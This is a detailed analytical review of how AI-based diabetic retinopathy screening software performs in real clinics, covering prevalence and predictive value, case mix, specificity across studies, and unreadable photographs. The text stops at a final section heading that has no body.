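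The third study is the better guide to how many cases such a system would miss in a clinic, because it has about seven times as many diseased cases as the second and used newer equipment. A clinic can reasonably expect the software to miss between one in eight and one in five of the diseased eyes that a human grader would have caught from the same photograph.

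## How the mix of patients changes what a result means

Patients at a hospital diabetes clinic, a suburban general practice and an Aboriginal Medical Service differ in age, in the type and duration of their diabetes, in the severity of any retinopathy and in their other eye conditions. These features make up a clinic's case mix. Case-mix shift occurs when clinics use a system on patients unlike those in the studies that tested it. If referable disease is more or less common in the new clinic, the predictive values change, even if the software's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Sensitivity and specificity can also change if the new patients have, for example, fainter lesions or more age-related eye disease.

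### Prevalence and the predictive value

Prevalence here means the share of the people screened who have referable DR. The positive predictive value depends on it and on the two accuracy figures:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of all patients whom the software flags correctly. The denominator adds those it flags by mistake. Across their five Australian clinics, Scheetz and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 87.7%. Keeping those two figures fixed and changing only the prevalence gives these results for every 1,000 people screened:

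| Prevalence | Correct flags | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19 | 121 | 14% | Fewer than 1 |
| 7% | 68 | 114 | 37% | 2 |
| 41% | 397 | 73 | 85% | 13 |

The number of false alarms is nearly the same in the top two rows because nearly everyone in both is free of referable disease. The predictive value more than doubles because there are more true cases. A clear result becomes less reassuring as prevalence rises. At 2% prevalence, about one in 1,400 people cleared by the software would have referable disease, compared with about one in 40 at 41%.

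### Endocrinology patients and Aboriginal patients in one study

The 7% and 41% in the table are the prevalences in the two kinds of clinic that Scheetz and colleagues studied. According to counts reconstructed from their published percentages, the software flagged 20 of the 21 people with referable disease at the Aboriginal Medical Service and raised nine false alarms. In the endocrinology clinics, it flagged all 11 people with referable disease and raised 12 false alarms.

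Flags were therefore correct in 20 of 29 cases (69%) at the Aboriginal service and 11 of 23 (48%) in endocrinology, even though specificity was much lower at the Aboriginal service (70.0%, against 91.5%). With so few flags, the difference between 69% and 48% could easily be due to chance, but the formula predicts a difference in that direction.

The mix of patients affected these predictive values through both prevalence and specificity. If only the prevalence had differed, the values would have been about 85% at the Aboriginal service and 37% at the endocrinology clinics, as in the table. Lower specificity at the Aboriginal service reduced its value to 69%, and higher specificity at the endocrinology clinics raised theirs to 48%. At the endocrinology clinics' prevalence, software with the accuracy it had at the Aboriginal service would be correct for only one in five of the patients it flagged.

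A prevalence of 41% is also unusually high for screening. Most of the disease was at the East Perth site, a walk-in eye clinic and the only site with a Topcon camera. Of the 32 people photographed on that camera, 17 had referable disease. That leaves four of 19 at the service's two general practices. People often go to a walk-in eye clinic because they are worried about their eyes. An Aboriginal Medical Service that screened everyone with diabetes might find a prevalence closer to that in national survey data, where about 10 in 100 Indigenous people with diabetes had disease worse than mild. At a prevalence of 10%, and with the study's overall accuracy, slightly fewer than half of the people flagged would have referable disease.

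### Seventeen flags in a general practice

Referable disease is rarer still in general practice. Kanagasingam, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*, tested their own software at a four-doctor practice in Midland, Western Australia. Over six months the practice saw 216 people with diabetes, and 193 agreed to have their retinas photographed by one of two nurses. The software flagged 17 patients. An ophthalmologist who read the same photographs found that two of the 17 needed referral, one with moderate and one with severe retinopathy. The other 15 were false alarms, which gives a positive predictive value of 12%.

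The published confidence interval for that 12% is 8% to 18%, which is far too narrow for 17 flags. An exact calculation gives about 1% to 36%, and even at the upper end most flags would be wrong.

The software cleared 176 of the 191 people without referable disease, a specificity of 92%. It had achieved 93% on stored images, so poor specificity does not explain this result. Those image collections had been assembled so that about one person in three had the disease, compared with one in a hundred in Midland. With the same specificity and a prevalence of one in three, about 86% of flags would have been right, assuming the software caught every case.

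Six of the 15 false alarms came from drusen, yellowish deposits that build up under the retina with age and can look like hard exudates. Reflections from a dirty lens, uneven lighting and the natural sheen of the retina caused others. Kanagasingam and colleagues recommend that an ophthalmologist look at every flagged photograph before the practice refers anyone. In Midland, the ophthalmologist would have read photographs of 17 people instead of 193, and the practice would have sent two of those 17 to a specialist.

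As a rule of thumb, about half of the flags are right when the false-alarm rate equals the prevalence. At a prevalence of 1%, that takes a specificity of about 99%. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (Sam, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher specificity at a hospital's general outpatient department in Monrovia, Liberia. Of 1,198 people screened, 11 had referable disease. The software flagged ten of them and raised four false alarms, for a specificity of 99.7% and a positive predictive value of 71%. But the average age was 43, only 52 people were known to have diabetes, and the study excluded people whose cataracts were too dense for a usable photograph. Most of those screened had healthy retinas that were easy to photograph, so a diabetes clinic using the same device should expect more false alarms.

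The newer Australian system that Joseph and colleagues tested had a specificity of 96.1%. If it performed as published, about 30% of its flags would be correct at a prevalence of 2%, roughly twice the figure for the older system. Most people it referred from an ordinary general practice would therefore still not have referable DR.

### How different patients change the accuracy itself

In practice, sensitivity and specificity vary, although the discussion so far has mostly held them fixed while prevalence changed. A study from a hospital diabetes unit in Lodi, in northern Italy, shows why they vary. Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, compared the output of DAIRET software with an ophthalmologist's grading of the same photographs in 1,051 people. The software reports only "suspected" or "not suspected",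 and the user cannot change its cut-off.

| Ophthalmologist's grade | People | Flagged by the software |
|---|---|---|
| No retinopathy | 866 | 161 (19%) |
| Mild | 160 | 85 (53%) |
| Moderate | 25 | 25 (100%) |

The software's sensitivity for any retinopathy was 59.5% at the Lodi clinic, where mild cases outnumbered moderate ones by more than six to one. If half of the people with retinopathy had had moderate disease, and the software had detected each grade at the same rate, its sensitivity would have been 77%.

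Specificity changes with the mix of patients for a similar reason. When only moderate or worse disease counts as referable, the software should clear people with mild retinopathy, but it flagged more than half of them. In Lodi they made up 16% of the patients it should have cleared, and specificity was 76.0%. If they had made up a third, specificity would have been about 70%, even though the software would have performed no worse on any individual patient. Epidemiologists call this a spectrum effect. It is one reason accuracy looks better in population surveys, where most eyes are healthy, than in clinics where many patients have early disease.

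### Endocrinology clinics outside Australia

In hospital diabetes and endocrinology clinics in other countries, specificity ranged from 66% to nearly 100%. The lowest figure comes from *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in a Tertiary Care Hospital* (Antaki, Hammana and colleagues, 2024), which reports a silent trial of the CARA system at the Centre hospitalier de l'Université de Montréal between September 2018 and January 2019. A technician took one photograph of each eye of 115 patients without dilating drops. The software analysed the photographs, and a senior grader employed by the manufacturer checked the output. Within a month, a hospital ophthalmologist who had not seen the result examined the patient.

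Excluding 15 patients with inconclusive results, CARA flagged 28 of 32 people with disease (a sensitivity of 87.5%) and correctly cleared 45 of 68 without it (a specificity of 66.2%). The four people it missed all had mild retinopathy that needed no treatment. Almost half of the people it flagged (23 of 51) did not have the disease.

Berrada, Crenier and colleagues (2026) had much better results at the endocrinology clinic of the Erasmus Hospital in Brussels. They screened 405 adults and analysed 353, excluding those with missing or unreadable photographs. One retinal specialist graded every image on the ETDRS scale. Sensitivity was 88.9%, about the same as in Montreal, but specificity was 98.7%. Anderson (2026), in *AI system shows high accuracy for diabetic retinopathy screening*, gives the patients' median age as 56 and median duration of diabetes as 13 years. The patients Scheetz and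 colleagues analysed in Australia had the same medians, but specificity there was 11 percentage points lower, so age and duration alone cannot account for such differences.

The Brussels result also has limits. The specialist and the software judged the same photographs, and only three patients had vision-threatening retinopathy, so the study mainly tested detection of moderate rather than severe disease. Anderson also reports that 23.5% of patients received a referral for a newly found eye problem, but only 15.7% of those referrals were for retinopathy. Retinopathy therefore led to a new referral in fewer than four of every 100 patients.

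*Diagnostic Accuracy and Real-Life Advantages of the MONA.health Artificial Intelligence Software* describes a test on 592 eyes of 296 patients at the Vuk Vrhovac University Clinic in Zagreb (2026). The software flagged all 64 eyes with referable disease and one of the other 528, for a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99.8%. An experienced nurse took all the photographs after dilating the patients' pupils. The researchers excluded anyone with macular degeneration, a blocked retinal vessel, mature cataract or difficulty cooperating. Only 17 of the 528 eyes without referable disease (3%) were borderline cases with mild retinopathy, compared with 16% of the equivalent group of patients in Lodi. The result therefore shows what the software can do in favourable conditions, with good photographs and few borderline eyes. All the Zagreb patients were white, and an earlier evaluation of the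 same product, which the Zagreb researchers cite, found a sensitivity of 84% in white patients.

The Zagreb paper's predictive values also show how much prevalence matters. The software flagged 19 eyes for macular oedema, and 13 of them (68%) had it, but the paper reports a predictive value of 86%. The formula for predictive value gives 86% at a prevalence of 6%, whereas only 2.2% of the eyes in the study had oedema. The published predictive value for retinopathy, 99.3%, fits a prevalence of 22%, about twice the clinic's own. The researchers seem to have calculated both values for a different population.

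Two other clinics had specificities of 96% to 97%, far above Montreal's and slightly below Brussels's. *Head to head comparison of diagnostic performance of three non-mydriatic cameras* (Doğan, Bilgin and colleagues, 2024) covers 900 volunteers recruited at an endocrinology department in Antalya, Turkey. The researchers excluded people with known retinopathy, previous eye surgery or any clouding that could spoil the picture, and dilated the pupils after five failed attempts without drops. *Clinical study of the application of artificial intelligence-assisted non-dilated fundus photography* (Hao, Zhao and colleagues) covers 14,305 people with type 2 diabetes photographed at a hospital endocrinology department in Tianjin, China, between 2018 and 2024.

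| Clinic | Disease counted as positive | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal | Any retinopathy or macular oedema | 87.5% | 66.2% |
| Lodi | Moderate or worse | 100% | 76.0% |
| Melbourne (Scheetz and colleagues) | English pre-proliferative threshold or macular oedema | 100% | 91.5% |
| Tianjin | Moderate or worse | 97.3% | 95.9% |
| Antalya, three cameras | More than mild | 90.5–95.7% | 95.9–97.2% |
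| Brussels | Referable disease on the ETDRS scale | 88.9% | 98.7% |
| Zagreb, counted by eye | Moderate or worse | 100% | 99.8% |

### Why specificity was so low in Montreal

Unlike the others, the Montreal study included patients with known retinopathy and other eye disease, set its threshold at any retinopathy, used software that predated modern neural networks, and took its reference standard from 28 ophthalmologists with no shared training in grading. Results from elsewhere help to separate these possible explanations for its findings.

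The mix of patients is the least likely cause of CARA's 66.2% specificity for retinopathy in the Montreal trial. That figure is counted by patient, which tends to give a lower result than counting by eye because either eye can set off a false alarm. Counted by eye, specificity was 71.4%, close to the 71% that the manufacturer, Diagnos, had measured before the trial on 509 eyes from several countries. Because specificity was about the same in a different group of patients, the patients probably do not explain it. However, the earlier figure is unpublished, and the researchers got it from the company as a personal communication.

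Lowering the disease threshold to include mild retinopathy can raise specificity if the software's output stays the same, because flags on mild cases become correct. This happened in Lodi, where specificity was 81.4% for any retinopathy and 76.0% for referable disease. A low threshold causes false alarms when developers set up the software to catch a single microaneurysm, because it then has to react to very small, faint spots, and some of those spots will be dust or reflections.

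Other systems show the same difficulty. *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI*, a pilot study of 128 people in Oslo, tested EyeArt, one of the systems authorised in the United States. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026) tested RetinaLyze in ten Danish general practices. RetinaLyze is an older product that does not use deep learning and looks only for red lesions. The figures below are for any retinopathy.

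| Place | Software | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, by eye | CARA | 88.2% | 71.4% |
| Oslo | EyeArt | 94.0% | 72.6% |
| Lodi, by patient | DAIRET | 59.5% | 81.4% |
| Denmark, by image | RetinaLyze | 73.7% | 90.2% |

The two systems that found most of the retinopathy also raised many false alarms, while the other two raised fewer but missed more disease. Montreal's specificity is therefore not unusual for software set to catch early disease, but higher specificity is possible. Antaki and colleagues cite a pooled estimate of 91% sensitivity and 92% specificity at the same threshold in other real-world studies.

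That gap suggests a problem with the algorithm. CARA's developers specified by hand which image features it should measure, rather than using a neural network. Antaki and colleagues think this accounts for part of the shortfall. The Danish result shows that an old method need not have low specificity, but RetinaLyze had some advantages in this comparison. The Danish patients all had type 2 diabetes, for less than eight years on average, and the researchers excluded images if their two graders disagreed about whether retinopathy was present. RetinaLyze also ignores bright spots, so it cannot mistake drusen for exudates, as the software in Midland did. CARA looks for both dark and bright lesions.

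Some of the software's apparent false alarms may have been mild retinopathy that the examiners overlooked. They used a slit lamp, a type of microscope, and did not routinely take photographs or OCT scans. In the best of the three studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists examining eyes directly found 73% of the disease. If the Montreal ophthalmologists had also found 73%, and the software had flagged the cases they missed at its usual rate, about ten of its 23 apparent false alarms would have been real disease. Its specificity would then have been about 77%, which is better but still low.

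A German study allows a partial check on this explanation. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) compared IDx-DR with ophthalmologists in 875 people admitted to a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg. Among patients whose photographs the system could analyse, it gave a more severe grade than the ophthalmologists in 41.0% of cases when they examined the eyes directly with dilated pupils, and in 43.6% when they graded the photographs. Changing the human method therefore made almost no difference there. However, Karlsburg used four experienced ophthalmologists, and 28 doctors without common training may well have been less consistent.

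Most of Montreal's apparent false alarms probably came from CARA's sensitivity to faint lesions and its older design, but some of the rest were probably real disease that had been missed. The proportions are unknown because no independent grader read the study's photographs. In the hospital's next trial, which tests a neural network from the same company, at least two retina specialists will grade the photographs. The recruitment target is 630 patients by December 2026.

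### Type 1 diabetes and long duration

Endocrinology clinics see many more people with type 1 diabetes than general practices do. These patients are often young, and reflections from the inner surface of young retinas can cause false positives. Scheetz and colleagues worried about this because the developers had trained the system on adults over 40, but they found higher specificity in type 1 diabetes (90.9%) than in type 2 (85.3%).

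The difference in specificity between type 1 and type 2 diabetes disappears when the two kinds of clinic are separated. All 51 patients at the Aboriginal Medical Service had type 2 diabetes, and they accounted for nine of the 15 false alarms among people with type 2. In the endocrinology clinics, reconstructed counts give a specificity of 91.7% (66 of 72) for type 2 diabetes and 90.9% (60 of 66) for type 1. The study therefore gives no reason to think that the system works better in type 1 diabetes, though its specificity was lower at the Aboriginal service. The 100% sensitivity in type 1 diabetes is based on four people.

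Vassallo and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Lodi, with lower specificity in type 1 diabetes and in people under 65. One false alarm they illustrate shows the kind of bright sheen that concerned the Australian team. But Berrada and colleagues report consistently high accuracy across demographic and clinical groups in Brussels. How type 1 diabetes affects accuracy probably depends on the software and on whether its training images included young people. Most studies include too few patients with type 1 diabetes to tell. They made up only 7.3% of patients in Lodi and 14 of 900 in Antalya.

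Duration of diabetes has a clearer effect on prevalence. In Brussels, people who had had diabetes for longer were more likely to have referable retinopathy, whether the software or the specialist did the grading. People with a higher HbA1c (a blood test of average glucose over the preceding months) at diagnosis were also more likely to have it. A clinic where many patients have long-standing diabetes can therefore expect a larger share of the software's positive results to be correct.

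A clinic cannot estimate how common referable disease is among its patients from how long they have had diabetes alone. At St Vincent's Hospital in Melbourne, patients had lived with diabetes for a median of 14 years and 7% had referable disease. At the Aboriginal Medical Service in Perth, the median was 15 years, and even on the paper's lower count 37% had referable disease. Recorded duration can also mislead, because type 2 diabetes may go unnoticed for years before diagnosis. In Tianjin, 17.2% of people diagnosed less than a year earlier already had retinopathy, not far below the 21.4% for all patients.

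### People who already have a diagnosis of retinopathy

Some studies screen everyone who comes to the clinic. Others leave out people already diagnosed with retinopathy, since an eye specialist should be seeing them anyway. The studies in Lodi and Antalya left them out, as did *Real-world integration of an autonomous artificial intelligence system for diabetic retinopathy screening* (Gil, Arad and colleagues, 2026), a study in an Israeli endocrinology clinic.

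Leaving them out can lower the prevalence in a hospital clinic to that of a general practice. In Lodi only 2.4% of the patients had referable disease, and 25 of the software's 271 flags were correct by that standard, a predictive value of 9%. This was slightly lower than in Midland, even though the software caught every referable case. Leaving these patients out also removes most of the advanced disease. None of the 1,051 patients in Lodi had severe or proliferative retinopathy, so the study could not measure how reliably the software finds the cases that most urgently need treatment.

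Including these patients raises the predictive value, but many of the correct flags are then for disease that staff already know about. Scheetz and colleagues included them, and the software made 31 correct flags, but there were only ten referrals for newly found retinopathy. The published predictive value of 60% therefore overstates how often a flag would lead to a useful referral. Patients with treated disease can also be harder to classify. In the pilot by Keel and colleagues, the software missed a patient who had had laser treatment.

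A clinic choosing a system needs evidence from patients selected the way it will select its own. If it plans to photograph only people without known retinopathy, the results from Lodi and Antalya are more relevant than those from Montreal or Karlsburg, where researchers accepted everyone. The clinic can also estimate the system's predictive value in advance by counting how many such patients in its records later turned out to have referable disease. It will need to revise that estimate as screening continues. In the first year, the software finds people whose disease has built up unnoticed, and they move to specialist care. Fewer undetected cases remain the following year, so a larger share of the flags will be false alarms even if the software performs exactly as before.

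## Photographs that cannot be read

Most accuracy figures for these systems cover only the people whose photographs both the software and the human graders could read. At the diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany, that would leave out more than a third of patients. In a study by Hunfeld and colleagues, staff there photographed 875 people without dilating drops. IDx-DR graded 555 of them (63.4%) and rejected the photographs of 228 (26.1%). Staff could not obtain a full set of photographs for the other 92 (10.5%).

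Papers tend to use "ungradable" for three different failures. The operator may get no usable picture, a trained person may be unable to tell from the picture whether the retina is healthy, or the software may reject a picture, sometimes one that a person could read. A clinic needs to know which of these is happening, because a dense cataract and an overly strict quality check need different remedies.

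### Why older patients are harder to photograph

A retinal camera sends a flash through the pupil and collects the light that returns through it. If the pupil is narrow, too little light gets back and the picture comes out dark or shadowed. Researchers in Karlsburg measured the pupils of 141 patients. The average pupil size was 4.28 mm among those who received a grade, 3.49 mm among those whose photographs the software rejected, and 2.65 mm among those without a full set of photographs. Only 32% of patients with pupils under 3 mm received a grade.

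Cataract, a clouding of the lens, scatters light and washes out small lesions. If a patient cannot keep still or look at the target light, the picture is blurred or misses the macula. A bright room also makes photography harder because it shrinks the pupils. The flash narrows both pupils too, so the second eye is harder to photograph than the first.

Retinal photographs are harder to read in older patients because pupils narrow and lenses cloud with age. Long-standing diabetes worsens both problems by damaging the nerves that widen the pupil and bringing on cataracts earlier. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* covers 53,998 American Indian and Alaska Native patients in a remote screening programme. Photographs were unreadable for 6.8% of patients under 50, 11.4% of those in their fifties, 19.3% of those in their sixties and 31.8% of those aged 70 or over.

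The Karlsburg failures were also more common among people with serious eye disease. Staff could not get a full set of photographs from 37% of patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, or from about 34% of patients who had had laser treatment. Hunfeld and colleagues tested each factor separately, so their results do not show how much of the difference was due to age and small pupils. Whatever the reason, accuracy figures that cover only readable photographs leave out many patients with the most advanced disease.

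### Montreal's fifteen inconclusive results

Most studies cannot measure how much disease they left out, because their reference standard is a human reading of the same failed photograph. Scheetz and colleagues, for example, could calculate only a best and a worst case. The Montreal trial is more informative because an ophthalmologist examined every patient in person, including the 15 for whom the CARA system gave no conclusive result.

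Eight of those 15 had referable disease, which in this trial meant any retinopathy or macular oedema. The table adds the 15 back to the 100 patients on whom the published figures are based, under two policies.

| What happens to the 15 patients | Referable cases caught | Sensitivity | Others cleared | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as published | 28 of 32 | 87.5% | 45 of 68 | 66.2% |
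| Sent home | 28 of 40 | 70.0% | 52 of 75 | 69.3% |
| All referred | 36 of 40 | 90.0% | 45 of 75 | 60.0% |

The software's output is the same in every row, but sensitivity varies by 20 percentage points depending on what the clinic does with inconclusive results. That is more than the gap between most competing products. Antaki and colleagues intend to refer patients with inconclusive results, so the bottom row is the fairest description of the service they propose. A clinic that bought the system for its 87.5% sensitivity but told these patients to come back next year would get the sensitivity in the middle row.

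The effect is larger for macular oedema. CARA's reported sensitivity was 100%, based on seven eyes out of seven. Five more eyes with oedema were among the 40 for which CARA gave no conclusive answer about oedema. If no one had examined those five, the service would have found seven of the 12 affected eyes, or 58%.

The 15 patients whose photographs could not be read had a mean age of 69.5, compared with 53.3 for the rest. Small pupils caused five of the failures, clouding in the eye caused two, and an uncooperative patient caused one. The other seven had no recorded problem with the eye or the patient, but the software either hit a processing error or did not reach its threshold for a decision. None of the 15 had severe or proliferative retinopathy, though three had macular oedema.

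Referable disease was more common among these 15 patients (53%) than among the other 100 (32%), but the group is so small that the difference could be due to chance. Other clinics have found less disease among patients whose photographs could not be read. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, a study of a handheld camera at a hospital medical clinic, one grader could not read 412 photographs taken without drops. Later examination found moderate or worse retinopathy in 3.9% of those eyes, slightly below the 5% among all participants. In *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*, 3,567 people had unreadable photographs at their first screening. At the next one, 62% had no retinopathy, 10% had some, and 28% had unreadable photographs again.

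An unreadable photograph is not a reliable sign of retinopathy, but it is not safe to treat it as a negative result either. Excluding these photographs from an evaluation can make a system look more accurate than it is. The size of this effect depends on how many photographs are excluded and how common retinopathy is among those patients. A clinic can learn how common it is only by examining some of them.

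Sam and colleagues reported very high accuracy for a smartphone-based camera in Liberia, but they excluded many of the people they enrolled. Of 1,589 adults, they excluded 232 because staff could get no usable picture, 203 of them with dense cataract, and another 159 because neither eye was readable. The published specificity of 99.7% therefore describes three-quarters of the adults enrolled. People with known diabetes most needed retinal screening, but 28 of the 80 (35%) who remained after the first exclusion had no readable eye. The researchers did not count these people as negative, and they referred those with persistently poor images to an eye clinic.

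### What the software does with a poor photograph

Most systems check a photograph's quality before they look for disease. Google's ARDA system makes separate checks for retinopathy and macular oedema, since a photograph may be clear enough to show haemorrhages but too hazy at the centre to judge oedema. For *Validation of a deep learning system for the detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Chia, Hersch and colleagues, 2024), a panel of specialists graded 1,682 photographs from an Aboriginal health service in Perth and found 11.8% unreadable for retinopathy and 17.3% unreadable for oedema.

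When a poor photograph passes the quality check, the software still grades it, and the clinic receives the same kind of report as for a clear one. Blur can hide microaneurysms and lead to a false all-clear, and reflections can cause false alarms, as they did in Midland.

*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes screening at a community health centre in Moga, a district of Punjab in northern India. An optometrist there photographed the eyes of 343 people with diabetes in the first half of 2022, without drops to dilate their pupils. The researchers had tested three commercial AI products beforehand and had the best one built into the camera. Human graders could not read the photographs of 50 of the 686 eyes, and 21 of those 50 eyes had cataract. The software rejected four of the 50, none of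 them with cataract, and graded the other 46.

Duggal and colleagues suggest that cataract caused false alarms and so lowered the software's specificity for any retinopathy, which they report as 64.7%, with a sensitivity of 99.6%. These two figures appear to be swapped. The software reported retinopathy in 124 eyes and the graders found it in 189, so the software cannot have caught more than about two-thirds of the cases. Swapping the figures would fit those counts. Missed disease is therefore the larger worry in Moga. Software that misses about a third of the retinopathy that people can see is unlikely to do better through a cataract, so a clear result for one of those 21 eyes is weak evidence that the eye is free of retinopathy.

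### How often different systems reject photographs

The best direct comparison comes from the Pilbara, where three systems processed the same 188 photographs. *A Real-World Comparison of Three Deep Learning Systems for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that ophthalmologists found 14 of them unreadable. SELENA+ rejected 24 photographs (almost 13%), of which the ophthalmologists could read 13 (54%). ARDA rejected four (2.1%), all of which the ophthalmologists also found unreadable. RetCAD rejected two readable photographs.

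The published accuracy figures exclude the photographs each system rejected, which improves SELENA+'s results more than the others'. Its specificity, already the lowest of the three at 80.8%, falls to about 75% if its 13 rejections of readable photographs count as referrals. Three of the 13 showed referable disease, so a service that ignored rejections would have missed those cases.

The Pilbara researchers consider it a strength that ARDA graded every photograph the ophthalmologists could read, but it also graded ten of the 14 they could not. A low rejection rate can mean that the software copes well with imperfect photographs or that its quality check is too weak, as in Moga. The table therefore separates readable photographs that the software rejected from unreadable ones that it graded, using counts reconstructed from published percentages where necessary.

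| Software and place | Unreadable to people | Of these, graded by the software | Readable to people but rejected by the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARDA, Pilbara (photographs) | 14 of 188 | 10 | 0 |
| SELENA+, Pilbara (photographs) | 14 of 188 | 3 | 13 |
| ARDA, Perth (photographs) | 199 of 1,682 | About 3 | About 80 |
| IDx-DR, Karlsburg (patients) | About 210 of 783 | About 22 | About 40 |
| Built-in software, Moga (eyes) | 50 of 686 | 46 | 0 |
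| Scheetz and colleagues' system, Melbourne and Perth (patients) | 33 of 236 | 29 | 0 |

IDx-DR rejected far more photographs than SELENA+ did, mostly because the photographs were poor. The Karlsburg ophthalmologists could not read about four-fifths of the rejected cases either.

The two rows for ARDA show very different rejection rates, about one photograph in six in Perth and one in 50 in the Pilbara. The Perth photographs were somewhat worse, probably because nobody there received drops, while staff in the Pilbara gave them when necessary. Photograph quality cannot fully explain the difference, because the software rejected nearly all the photographs that specialists found unreadable in Perth but graded most of those in the Pilbara. The software's version or settings may have changed between the studies. The human graders may also have meant different things by "unreadable".

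### Experts disagree about what is readable

Specialists differ greatly in judging whether a photograph is good enough to rule out a haemorrhage. Chia and colleagues gave the Perth photographs to a single retina specialist, who rejected only 67.8% of those that the three-person panel had found unreadable. The software rejected 98.5% of them, but it also rejected 5.5% of the photographs the panel could read, compared with 0.8% for the specialist.

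Panels also disagree with one another about which images are unreadable. Chia and colleagues went back to an earlier study in which different three-person panels had graded the same images. On average, a panel rejected only 44% of the images that another panel had found unreadable. Even a perfect quality check would seem to make many mistakes when judged against such an inconsistent reference standard.

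Chia and colleagues counted unreadable photographs, along with referable disease, as cases that should be referred. On that measure, the software's sensitivity dropped from 98.0% to 93.7% and the specialist's from 87.1% to 74.4%. Of the software's errors, 53% were disagreements with the panel about whether a photograph without referable disease was readable. The measure is closer to what a clinic experiences, since every rejected photograph takes up somebody's time, but part of the drop depends on how strictly the panel judged readability.

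### Eleven clinics in Thailand

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Google researchers Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that were trying out the company's software. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The developers had trained the software on high-quality images and set it to reject any that fell below a fixed standard.

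Under the study's original rules, a patient whose photograph was rejected was referred to a specialist at another clinic on another day. This frustrated nurses who could see nothing wrong in the picture, and some spent time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that the team then changed the rules so that eye specialists reviewed rejected photographs together with the patient's records, instead of referring everyone automatically.

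*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) describes a later, larger Thai study at nine primary care sites. Of 7,651 patients, 31.5% received a referral for retinopathy, macular oedema, unreadable photographs or poor vision. The abstract does not separate these reasons, so the share due to photographs alone is unclear. The study also excluded patients if staff could not photograph either eye, and a national programme would need another way to examine them.

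### Retakes, training and a dark room

Retaking a photograph takes a minute and corrects a blink, a blur or a badly aimed camera. It does not help with a cataract, and another flash makes a small pupil smaller. The Karlsburg protocol did not allow retakes after the software rejected a picture, so its 26.1% rejection rate is probably higher than a normal service would see. In Liberia, operators made up to two further attempts, but 11.7% of the people in the final group still had no readable photograph of either eye.

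Practice helps more. The share of photographs rejected for one Karlsburg operator, a medical student, fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a 196-day break during the pandemic. Of the two nurses, one did not get a full set of photographs for 15.8% of patients, compared with 3.3% for the other. A clinic that screens a few patients a month should expect results closer to the student's early results than to those of the fourth day.

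Darkening the room is a cheap way to improve the photographs. In Moga, staff sealed the windows and had patients sit in the dark for at least two minutes so that their pupils would widen naturally. Duggal and colleagues report that uncontrolled lighting and power problems had made 26% of images unreadable. They report that the share fell below 5% after they set up the dark room, adjusted the seating and made other repairs. They made these changes together, so the effect of darkness alone is unknown.

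### Drops for everyone, for some or for nobody

England's national programme gives everyone dilating drops and takes two photographs of each eye, while Scotland's usually takes one photograph without drops. *The English National Screening Programme for diabetic retinopathy 2003–2016* cites a study in which 1.5% of dilated two-photograph sets were unreadable. In the Scottish study of newly diagnosed patients, 7.6% had an unreadable photograph and no record of a further examination. The patients and methods differed, but the Scottish figure is higher, as one would expect.

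Dilating drops take time to work and blur near vision for several hours, and many services advise patients not to drive until the blurring wears off. This is a serious drawback for patients who have driven a long way to a remote clinic. In rare cases, the drops also trigger acute angle-closure glaucoma, a sudden and painful rise in pressure inside the eye. Hunfeld and colleagues avoided drops because of this risk, since a screening site may have no ophthalmologist at hand.

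Giving drops only when they are needed avoids most of this trouble and probably gains most of the benefit. In the American trial of IDx-DR, where nearly a quarter of participants had drops, the system gave a result for 96.1%, against 63.4% without drops in Karlsburg. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of drops, because the German patients were in hospital, the protocol did not allow retakes, and the American percentage leaves out people whose photographs the reading centre could not grade. Even so, the size of the difference is a strong argument against ruling out drops in a clinic with many older patients. The pupil measurements also suggest that staff can give drops straight away when a pupil is under 3 mm, sparing the patient repeated flashes for photographs that will probably fail.

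Drops cannot clear a cloudy lens. In the handheld-camera study, 69% of the unreadable eyes had some lens opacity.

### Better cameras

The choice of camera affects the failure rate, though few studies isolate its effect. In Karlsburg, staff failed to get a full set of photographs from 40% of the 47 patients examined with a Zeiss camera, compared with about 9% of the other patients. Nobody assigned patients to cameras at random, so differences in operators or patients may explain part of the gap.

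Cameras also fail in different ways. *Image quality comparison of AirDoc portable retina camera versus eyer* found lighting problems in 75% of Eyer pictures and 41% of AirDoc pictures. But the AirDoc produced more unreadable pictures, with focus problems in 20% of them compared with 7% for the Eyer. Poor focus can spoil the whole picture, while uneven lighting still leaves part of the retina visible.

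Before relying on a manufacturer's test of a camera, a clinic should check the participants' pupil sizes. In *Performance of a New Tabletop Non-mydriatic Fundus Camera*, the median pupil was 5.1 mm wide and only 17% of participants were over 60. Even with patients this easy to photograph, the established Topcon camera produced more pictures of excellent or acceptable quality than the new one. The results give little indication of how well either camera would photograph a 75-year-old with 3 mm pupils.

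### Referring every failure

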